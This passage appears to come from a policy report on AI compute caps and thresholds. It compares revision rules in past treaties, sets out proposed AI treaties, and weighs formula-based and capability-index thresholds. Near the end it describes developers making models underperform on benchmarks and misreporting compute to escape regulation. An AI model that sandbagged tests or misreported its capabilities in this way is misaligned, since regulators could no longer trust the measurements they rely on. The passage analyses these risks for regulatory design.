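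*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), lists adjustments made at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Almost all of them tightened the limits. The original treaty would have halved the main CFCs by 1998. In 1990 members decided to end them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries forward to 1996. They also reduced the allowance for HCFCs, a less damaging substitute, by lowering a percentage in its formula from 3.1 to 2.8 (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*), and agreed further HCFC cuts in 2007 (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed in 2007 in Montreal*, 2007). The 2018 adjustment loosened the rules slightly by letting countries use their small remaining HCFC allowance for a few more purposes, such as maintaining fire-fighting equipment, but did not enlarge the allowance.

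These revisions made it harder to predict the dates of changes but easier to predict their direction. A chemical company that planned in 1988 to be selling half its old volume of CFCs by 1998 found that it could sell almost none in rich countries from 1996. But nobody had much reason to build a new CFC plant in the hope of a looser limit, because loosening it would have required the support of two-thirds of the voting countries, including majorities of both rich and poor countries. In the earlier example of the AI cluster, building is profitable only if the chance of a higher cap is at least two-thirds, and a rule like this would probably keep the chance well below that.

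Other features made it easier for governments to accept lower limits. Developing countries got extra time and a fund to help them comply, and members could exempt essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Above all, companies could sell substitutes that did less harm. An AI developer under a compute cap can also substitute better algorithms, but these can lead to the dangerous capability that the cap was meant to prevent.

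The original voting rule required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of all consumption, which gave the heaviest users of the chemicals great power to block a change. A 1990 amendment, which UNEP reproduces, replaced this condition with the two separate majorities. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had also agreed on the fund.

Members appear to have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so there is no evidence yet from this treaty of how a country behaves after losing a vote on a limit. The possibility of a vote may still have helped members reach consensus, since a government that expected to lose had a reason to settle.

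### Adding Novichoks to the chemical weapons list

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also has a fast procedure, though members have used it far less. The convention bans chemical weapons and lists chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. A single negative vote defeats an ordinary amendment, but members can use the simpler, faster procedure for technical changes to the lists and to most of the quantities that trigger a declaration.

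A member sends its proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who evaluates it within 60 days. The organisation's Executive Council then recommends that members adopt or reject it. If no member objects within 90 days, the recommendation stands. If a member objects, the question goes to the conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. An approved change binds all members 180 days after notification.

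Members first changed the list in 2019. In March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding this class of chemicals to the list, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). AP reported that Russia objected at first but relented after making its own proposal. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, according to OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). The changes took effect in June 2020, twenty months after the first proposal.

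When the changes were announced, the OPCW's head said they showed the convention could adapt to changing threats, Chemistry World reported. It did adapt, but only modestly, because it already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Listing Novichoks mainly added controls on making and keeping them. Russia gave up little that it could lawfully have kept, and it got its own chemicals listed. The episode probably strengthened the convention, but it is little evidence of whether a great power would accept a new limit on something it valued and was openly doing.

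### A limit that rose with outsiders' ships

Both procedures work best when every important country is a member. In 1936, Britain, France and the United States had to plan for Japan staying outside their *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, because Japan had walked out of the naval talks in London. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but the gun limit would return to 16 inches unless Japan and Italy accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose.

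For tonnage, the treaty had an "escalator clause". If a country outside the treaty built a ship above the limits, each member could exceed them as far as it thought its security required. The member first had to tell the others what it planned and why, then consult them on keeping the excess small. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history site, adds that a member could in theory abandon the whole treaty on security grounds.

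Members used the clause in 1938, when Japan would not give assurances that it was keeping to 35,000 tons. After three months of talks, the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch gun limit, according to the British navy minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1938). The *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) took effect when they signed it on 30 June, and Italy joined in December.

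Without the clause, the three countries would have had to obey a limit that a likely enemy ignored, or give up limits. With it, they agreed on a new number instead of each choosing its own. But they had to guess what Japan was building. The battleship *Yamato*, already under construction, was to displace about 64,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns. The new limit lasted fourteen months, until war ended the treaty in September 1939.

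An escalator clause keeps members in a treaty by letting them raise their limit when an outsider exceeds it. That made some sense for battleships, because a navy could use larger ships to defend against another navy's larger ships. It makes less sense for a cap meant to prevent uncontrollable AI, since a second dangerous model would not cancel the danger from the first. The proposal by Scher and colleagues has no such clause. If an outsider trained above the cap, members would respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

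### What the proposed AI treaties allow

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time* in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute. Governments would lower it over the years as training methods improved, with no exceptions for themselves or their militaries. The passages describing this proposal contain neither a figure nor a procedure for choosing one. Even if governments agree that the ceiling may only fall, someone still has to decide how far to lower it. If the ceiling started at 10^24 FLOP, it would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 after three years to offset a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, or to 10^21 to offset a tenfold yearly gain.

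Miotti drafted a treaty later that year. It would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Members would hold a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, and Miotti expects both figures to fall. A new agency would later take over adjusting the thresholds, and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build superhuman AI safely. But the draft commits members only to negotiate in good faith about creating this agency, and it has no voting rule for the agency or the conference. Under the ordinary law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so two members could end up with different thresholds.

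Miotti's draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of their training in shorter formats, so under a literal reading much of a modern training run would not count. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the total operations in whatever format the developer used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

The draft sets the same 10^24 cap for new models and a separate cap of 10^23 on further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24, and anyone could download many of them, so the lower cap is meant to stop people from improving them substantially. The technical body could also permit particular runs above the cap, such as those for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. It would test legally trained models to see whether the thresholds need changing.

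The United States and China could amend the treaty as soon as they agreed, unless they had admitted other countries to the Executive Council. Other members could only recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. Small members would therefore have to accept changes they opposed, while the United States and China could each block any change.

| Proposal | Starting cap | Who may revise it | Vote needed | Direction | Notice to leave |
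|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No figure | Not specified | Not specified | Down | Not specified |
| Miotti | 10^24 | A future agency, with yearly reviews by members | Not specified | Expected to fall, but the agency may lift the ban | 6 months |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for further training of older models | Technical body, overseen by the Executive Council | Consensus of the council, after an emergency period of 30 days | Up or down | 12 months |

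Researchers and campaigners wrote these proposals, and no government has adopted any of them.

Lowering the cap would also mean revising other numbers. Scher and colleagues would allow unmonitored clusters of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They calculate that such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, which is too slow to be practical. With a cap of 10^23, the same cluster could break the limit in about ten weeks, so the parties would probably have to lower the chip limit too. Yet according to the draft's commentary, finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult. This is one reason the draft would restrict research into better algorithms, since the cap would not need to fall if efficiency stopped improving.

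### When a rival loses the vote

If only the United States and China voted, a majority would require both, so neither could be outvoted. If other countries voted too, the voting rule would determine which of the two could be outvoted more easily. Suppose the United States had 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China had 15 percent. Under a rule like Montreal's original one, the majority would have to represent at least half of that capacity, so the United States could block any change by itself, but China could not. Giving each country one vote would remove the US advantage, but both countries would then depend on the votes of governments with few advanced chips of their own.

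The United States, China and Russia all belong to the ozone and chemical weapons treaties, so they have accepted in principle that a majority may change technical rules over their objections. They have much less experience of losing such a vote. The closest case came in June 2018, when OPCW members gave the organisation power to say who was responsible for a chemical attack. Supporters could pass the measure only by a vote, which they won 82 to 24 over Russian opposition. CBW Events, which chronicles chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, writes that the vote was politically damaging. At a review conference that November, members could not agree on a final report, mainly because of the same dispute. Russia stayed in the convention, but the vote had not reduced any quantity Russia was allowed to have.

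A losing country will probably stay in a compute treaty as long as

c ≤ B + P

where c is what the new number costs it, B is what it gains from the other members' continued restraint, and P is the penalty for leaving. If B is 6 and P is 2, the majority can impose a loss of up to 8. Beyond that, the losing country does better to walk out, so the right to leave works like a veto over large changes. Governments could increase P, but they would also know before joining that a hostile majority could impose more on them.

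In 2006 a US federal appeals court refused to treat decisions by Montreal Protocol members as enforceable American law. The decisions concerned exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, and the court thought that enforcing them would raise constitutional doubts about letting an international body make law for the United States. They were not formal adjustments to the protocol's limits, but senators would probably raise the same objection to a compute cap that foreign governments could lower.

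Rivals might accept majority votes on counting rules, or on small reductions within a range both had approved in advance. Either seems unlikely to accept an open-ended power to lower the cap while it still thinks larger models would give it a military or economic advantage. If both came to believe that such models threatened everyone, they would accept a binding vote more readily, but they would also find it easier to agree without one.

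Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either country could end an emergency reduction by withholding its approval. Negotiators could reverse this, so that the lower cap stayed unless both countries voted to end it. The World Trade Organization similarly adopts rulings in trade disputes unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The United States later disabled the organisation's appeals body by refusing to approve new judges. If a rule kept a compute cap low without a rival's consent, good drafting alone would not protect it from similar resistance.

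### Opting out and leaving

Some treaties combine majority votes with a right to opt out. Members of the International Whaling Commission set catch limits by a three-quarters vote, but a country that objects in time is exempt. In 1982 they voted 25 to 7 to reduce commercial catch limits to zero. Norway objected and still hunts whales commercially. Japan also objected but later withdrew its objection under American pressure. It left the commission in 2019, after members rejected its proposal to allow commercial whaling again.

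The whaling limit could survive these exceptions because Norwegian whaling did not make it dangerous for other countries to stop. A compute cap would be more fragile. If either China or the United States opted out of a reduction, the other would have to let its rival train larger models or drop the reduction too. The right to opt out would therefore give each of the two almost a veto, while smaller members remained bound by a number that no longer restrained one of the largest developers.

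Withdrawal could end a compute cap's effect almost at once. Miotti's draft lets a country leave on the same terms as the 1974 treaty, with six months' notice, and does not require it to give up its chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half their rated speed would pass 10^24 operations in under six hours. A departing country with such a data centre could prepare a much larger run during the notice period and start it on the day its withdrawal took effect.

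Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a year's notice. During that year, the departing country would have to disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or hand control of them to the remaining council members. It would still face sanctions or attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. They acknowledge that these terms go further than those they found in earlier treaties. A small country might comply, but a nuclear power leaving to train larger models would have a strong reason to keep its chips.

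Some proposals offer countries stronger guarantees through shutdown switches that let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, or through chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes controls over who can operate very large clusters above a set threshold. Such controls could make a new cap take effect even in a country that had voted against it, as long as that country could not remove the controls or make its own chips. But a government would want to be very sure that the countries it gave this power could not also outvote it.

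## Thresholds that adjust by formula

Most of the thresholds described so far change only when a government, an agency or a group of treaty members decides to change them. Legislators can instead write a formula into the law, so that the number changes on a schedule without separate approval each time. No AI law now in force adjusts its compute threshold this way, but American law has long adjusted one sum of money by formula but not another.

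### Merger notices and cash reports

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government before completing it. In 2000 Congress required the deal size that triggers this duty to be adjusted every year in line with gross national product, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds and Fees Announced* (2026). The main threshold started at $50 million. It rose from $126.4 million in 2025 to $133.9 million in 2026, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026) shows.

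GNP measures the size of the economy, so this threshold rises with growth as well as with prices. Consumer prices have risen about 75% since 2003, the base year for the adjustment, so a threshold tied only to prices would now be about $88 million. The threshold can also fall without a vote, as it did in 2021, when it went from $94 million to $92 million after the pandemic recession.

Banks must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that figure by regulation in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Adjusted, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. Banks and other financial institutions filed roughly 167 million reports in the ten fiscal years to 2023, and law enforcement agencies looked up only about 5 percent of them in the Treasury's database. If the threshold had kept pace with inflation,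 institutions would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports in every year since 2014.

The Treasury set the cash threshold by regulation and could have amended it, but the threshold has stayed the same for 54 years. In September 2026 the Treasury was still considering an increase, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in October 2025 would raise the threshold to $30,000, less than half of what it would be if it had kept up with inflation, and then adjust it for inflation every five years.

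A formula would have spared banks a lot of paperwork, but it might have eliminated some reports that investigators used. GAO therefore advised the Treasury to study which reports go unread before choosing a remedy.

### Two formulas for compute

A formula for training compute could follow either algorithmic efficiency or the size of the largest training runs. An efficiency-adjusted threshold falls as developers learn to do more with less compute:

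E(t) = T₀ / a^t

T₀ is the starting threshold, a is the yearly gain in efficiency, and t is the number of years. A relative threshold is a fixed share of the largest known training run:

R(t) = s × F₀ × g^t

Here s is the share, F₀ is the largest run at the start, and g is its yearly growth. Suppose the starting threshold is 10^26 FLOP, efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, the largest run starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and grows 4.5-fold a year, and the share is one-tenth.

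| Years from start | Largest run | Efficiency-adjusted threshold | Relative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 10^27 |

The relative threshold starts at half the efficiency-adjusted one and is 63 times higher two years later. Dividing one formula by the other shows why:

R(t) / E(t) = (s × F₀ / T₀) × (a × g)^t = 0.5 × 11.25^t

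Better algorithms lower one threshold while larger runs raise the other, so the two rates multiply and the ratio grows 11.25-fold each year.

Matching a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations at the end of the second year would have taken 1.25 × 10^27 operations with the methods available at the start, more than twelve times the original threshold. The efficiency-adjusted formula therefore covers the model. The relative formula exempts it, because the largest run is by then about fifty times bigger. The first formula suits a regulator that wants to find dangerous capabilities, and the second suits one that wants to follow the frontier.

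The efficiency-adjusted threshold depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of how fast training efficiency improves. If efficiency doubles each year, a threshold of 10^26 falls to 2.5 × 10^25 in two years. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the rate Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks most likely, the threshold falls to 10^24 in the same period. The relative threshold needs no such estimate, because the regulator can apply the share to the largest actual run. The growth rate of the largest runs matters only for predicting future thresholds.

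An efficiency-adjusted threshold also needs a floor. If efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would fall from 10^26 to 10^23 in about seven and a half years. The European Commission starts to treat models as general-purpose at 10^23, so without a floor, duties meant for a few advanced models would by then apply to nearly every general-purpose model.

A relative formula would not work as a cap. If nobody may train above one-tenth of the largest run to date, no lawful run can exceed that run, so the cap never changes. If the formula used the largest run of the past year instead, the cap would fall at least tenfold every year. A cap that has to keep pace with better algorithms needs the efficiency-adjusted formula, even though the rate in that formula is uncertain.

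### How many models a relative threshold covers

Kumar and Manning forecast how many new models each year would come close to the largest training run. In their illustration, a regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period and applies extra duties to any model trained in that period that is at least a tenth as large. The table gives their forecast for 2025 to 2028 and the actual counts for 2020 to 2023.

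| Threshold as a share of the largest run | Median new models a year, 2025–2028 | 90 percent intervals, 2025–2028 | Actual counts, 2020 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a third | 6–8 | 2–17 | 3, 4, 5, 5 |
| A tenth | 14–16 | 6–35 | 7, 19, 16, 11 |
| About a thirtieth | 20–24 | 11–55 | 11, 27, 22, 17 |

By contrast, the median forecasts imply that about 22 new models crossed the fixed threshold of 10^25 in 2025 and that about 48 will in 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing much more easily for 15 models a year, although the actual number could be less than half that or more than double.

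The forecast is steady partly because Kumar and Manning assumed that large and small models would keep the same shares of compute. Under that assumption, the number of models near the top changes little from year to year, however large the runs become.

When the largest training run stops growing, more models can come within a factor of ten of it, as their figure for 2024 shows. They took OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as that year's largest model, slightly smaller than Gemini Ultra the year before. The median number of models within a factor of ten of it was 31, about twice the forecast for later years, because smaller developers had caught up. The same thing may be happening now, since no publicly known run has exceeded Grok 4, which came out in mid-2025. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would have stayed at 5 × 10^25 FLOP since then.

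The regulator would also have to decide what happens to older models. If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year, a model that set the record at its release falls below one-tenth of the new record after about 18 months. The developer might then ask to be released from its duties. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

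### The American chip rule of January 2025

The Commerce Department once issued a compute threshold that could rise by formula. It was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which restricted exports of AI chips and required a licence to export the weights of some AI models. Weights are the numerical values a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Officials would normally have refused a licence for exports outside a list of 18 close partners.

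The requirement applied to closed models, whose developers have not published the weights, if training took at least 10^26 operations. It exempted those weaker than the best open-weight model, which anyone can download. In effect, the threshold was

T = max(10^26, N)

where N is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one. A better open-weight model could push the threshold above 10^26, but nothing in the formula could take it lower. There was also an allowance for companies that further trained a published model. They stayed outside the control if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of N, whichever was higher.

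The bureau reasoned that someone with harmful plans could download the best open-weight model and would have no reason to obtain a weaker closed one. Presidents had used a similar argument to raise the limit on computer exports, but they relied on manufacturers' forecasts of what would soon be on sale. The 2025 formula relied on existing models, which companies would have found harder to exaggerate.

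The rule did not say clearly how to work out N. It referred to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" without naming them, and did not specify whose training methods to assume. The bureau observed that closed developers were getting more capability from the same compute. Suppose the best open-weight model took 4 × 10^26 operations and a closed developer could match it with 2 × 10^26. If that developer trained a model with 3 × 10^26, it would be more capable than the open one and should need a licence. But if N meant the open developer's 4 × 10^26, the closed model would not need one.

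Exporters could decide for themselves whether the exemption applied, with help from published guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. They could also ask the bureau to classify the model.

Any developer, including a Chinese company that the rule was meant to restrain, could have raised the American threshold by publishing a strong enough open model. That is defensible for an export control, but the same formula would work badly as a safety trigger, because a regulator has reason to examine a dangerous closed model even if a similar open one exists.

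*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the rule, seems to go too far in arguing that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic. The bureau judged the best closed models to be ahead of the best open ones, so the strongest closed models would have needed a licence once they passed 10^26. At the time, though, the bureau did not think any model met the conditions, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

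The formula never took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

### An index of capability

A regulator could also measure capability directly instead of counting operations. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggested a way to do this in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The Commission has not adopted the proposal.

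The regulator first collects many models' scores on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests. It then applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat this combination as a measure of general capability. With more than 30 models and four benchmarks, they obtained

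Index = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98P − 5.25

K is the score on a test of broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro), S on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-diamond), M on hard mathematics problems (MATH level 5) and P on programming (HumanEval). Each score runs from 0 to 1.

The threshold is the index of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example and got a threshold of 0.99. A model scoring 70 percent on knowledge, 50 on science, 60 on mathematics and 90 on programming would have an index of about 1.37, so it would count as having high-impact capabilities.

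An index like this would catch a distilled model that performs well despite using little training compute. It would also reflect better training data, which a count of operations doesn't measure. But a model has no final score until it exists, so an index is better suited to checking or supplementing a compute threshold than to replacing it as an early warning.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. They would retire a benchmark once the three best models come within one percentage point of the maximum score. Without replacements, the index would stop distinguishing between the best models, since perfect marks on all four benchmarks give an index score of only 4.90. By mid-2025 they suspected that leading models were close to the maximum score on two of the four.

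Each new set of benchmarks changes the scale, so the regulator has to test the reference model again to find the new threshold. Outsiders could struggle to tell how much the standard had really changed, as they did when the American government replaced its unit for computer speed in 2006. The threshold would stand for the same capability on every scale if the regulator kept GPT-4o as the reference, but it would follow the frontier if the regulator chose a newer model each time. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the threshold to rise, because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Their formula automates the comparison between models, but updating the threshold still depends on which reference model the regulator chooses.

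### Who measures the inputs

Government statisticians calculate GNP, and no merging company can noticeably change it, but the formulas for compute thresholds would depend on information held by the regulated companies.

Under a relative threshold, one developer's figure for its largest run would set the threshold for everybody. Suppose the threshold is one-tenth of the largest run, and the leading developer reports 10^27 operations instead of the true 5 × 10^26. The threshold doubles from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26. The developer's largest model is still subject to full duties, but any smaller models it trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations escape them. If the developer instead reported only 2 × 10^26, the threshold would fall to 2 × 10^25, which would bring smaller rivals under the law, and its own largest model would still be covered. Keeping the largest run secret could also lower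 the threshold if the regulator relied on public information. Basing the threshold on the average of the five largest runs would reduce any one company's influence, but it would not help much if several companies misreported in the same direction.

Training efficiency is harder to measure and easier to hide. Developers know how much compute better methods have saved them, and they gain from a low official estimate because it keeps the threshold high. They can keep the estimate low without lying by publishing less about how they train their models. An error in the estimate also compounds each year. If efficiency actually improves fourfold a year and the formula assumes 2.5-fold, the threshold will be about ten times too high after five years.

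With a capability index, developers could deliberately make their models do badly on the tests. In the example above, the developer would have to lower its model's score on the knowledge test by about 15 percentage points to bring the index below 0.99. But to save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would stop testing any model that scored below 65 percent on that test and presume that it lacked high-impact capabilities, so the developer would need to lower the score by only six points. They call the 65 percent figure illustrative, but any early cut-off on a single test makes cheating easier.

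They argue that a developer would hurt its reputation by scoring badly on well-known tests. They would also ban training on the test questions, and would use the regulator's own result if the regulator got much better performance with the same method. The last safeguard is the most convincing, provided the regulator has the staff to run the tests. Reputation is a weaker safeguard because a company could still advertise higher scores obtained with more elaborate methods than the official procedure allows.

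### Discretion in choosing the formula

A formula leaves fewer occasions for lobbying but makes the first one more important. If companies persuaded legislators to set the relative threshold at one-fifth of the largest run instead of one-tenth, the threshold would be twice as high in every later year. The choice of index can matter just as much. The merger threshold is about $46 million higher today because legislators tied it to GNP instead of prices, and few people outside competition law would have noticed that choice.

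Formulas that depend on benchmarks leave more decisions to officials. Under the proposal to the Joint Research Centre, the regulator would decide which tests to include, when a test is too expensive and which model is borderline. In a simplified version, it could also choose the weights. It is mostly sensible to leave these decisions to experts, but companies could dispute each one every six months.

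Legislators also have to decide whether anyone may override the formula. A formula based only on the comparison between Grok 4 and GPT-5, which implied a yearly efficiency gain of more than 200 million-fold, would lower the threshold from 10^26 to below 10^18 in a year. Averaging over many models would prevent most errors of this kind, but a sensible law would still let an official reject an absurd result. To keep the official from setting the number at will, the law could let them suspend an adjustment only for a few months, with published reasons, and leave permanent changes to the legislature.
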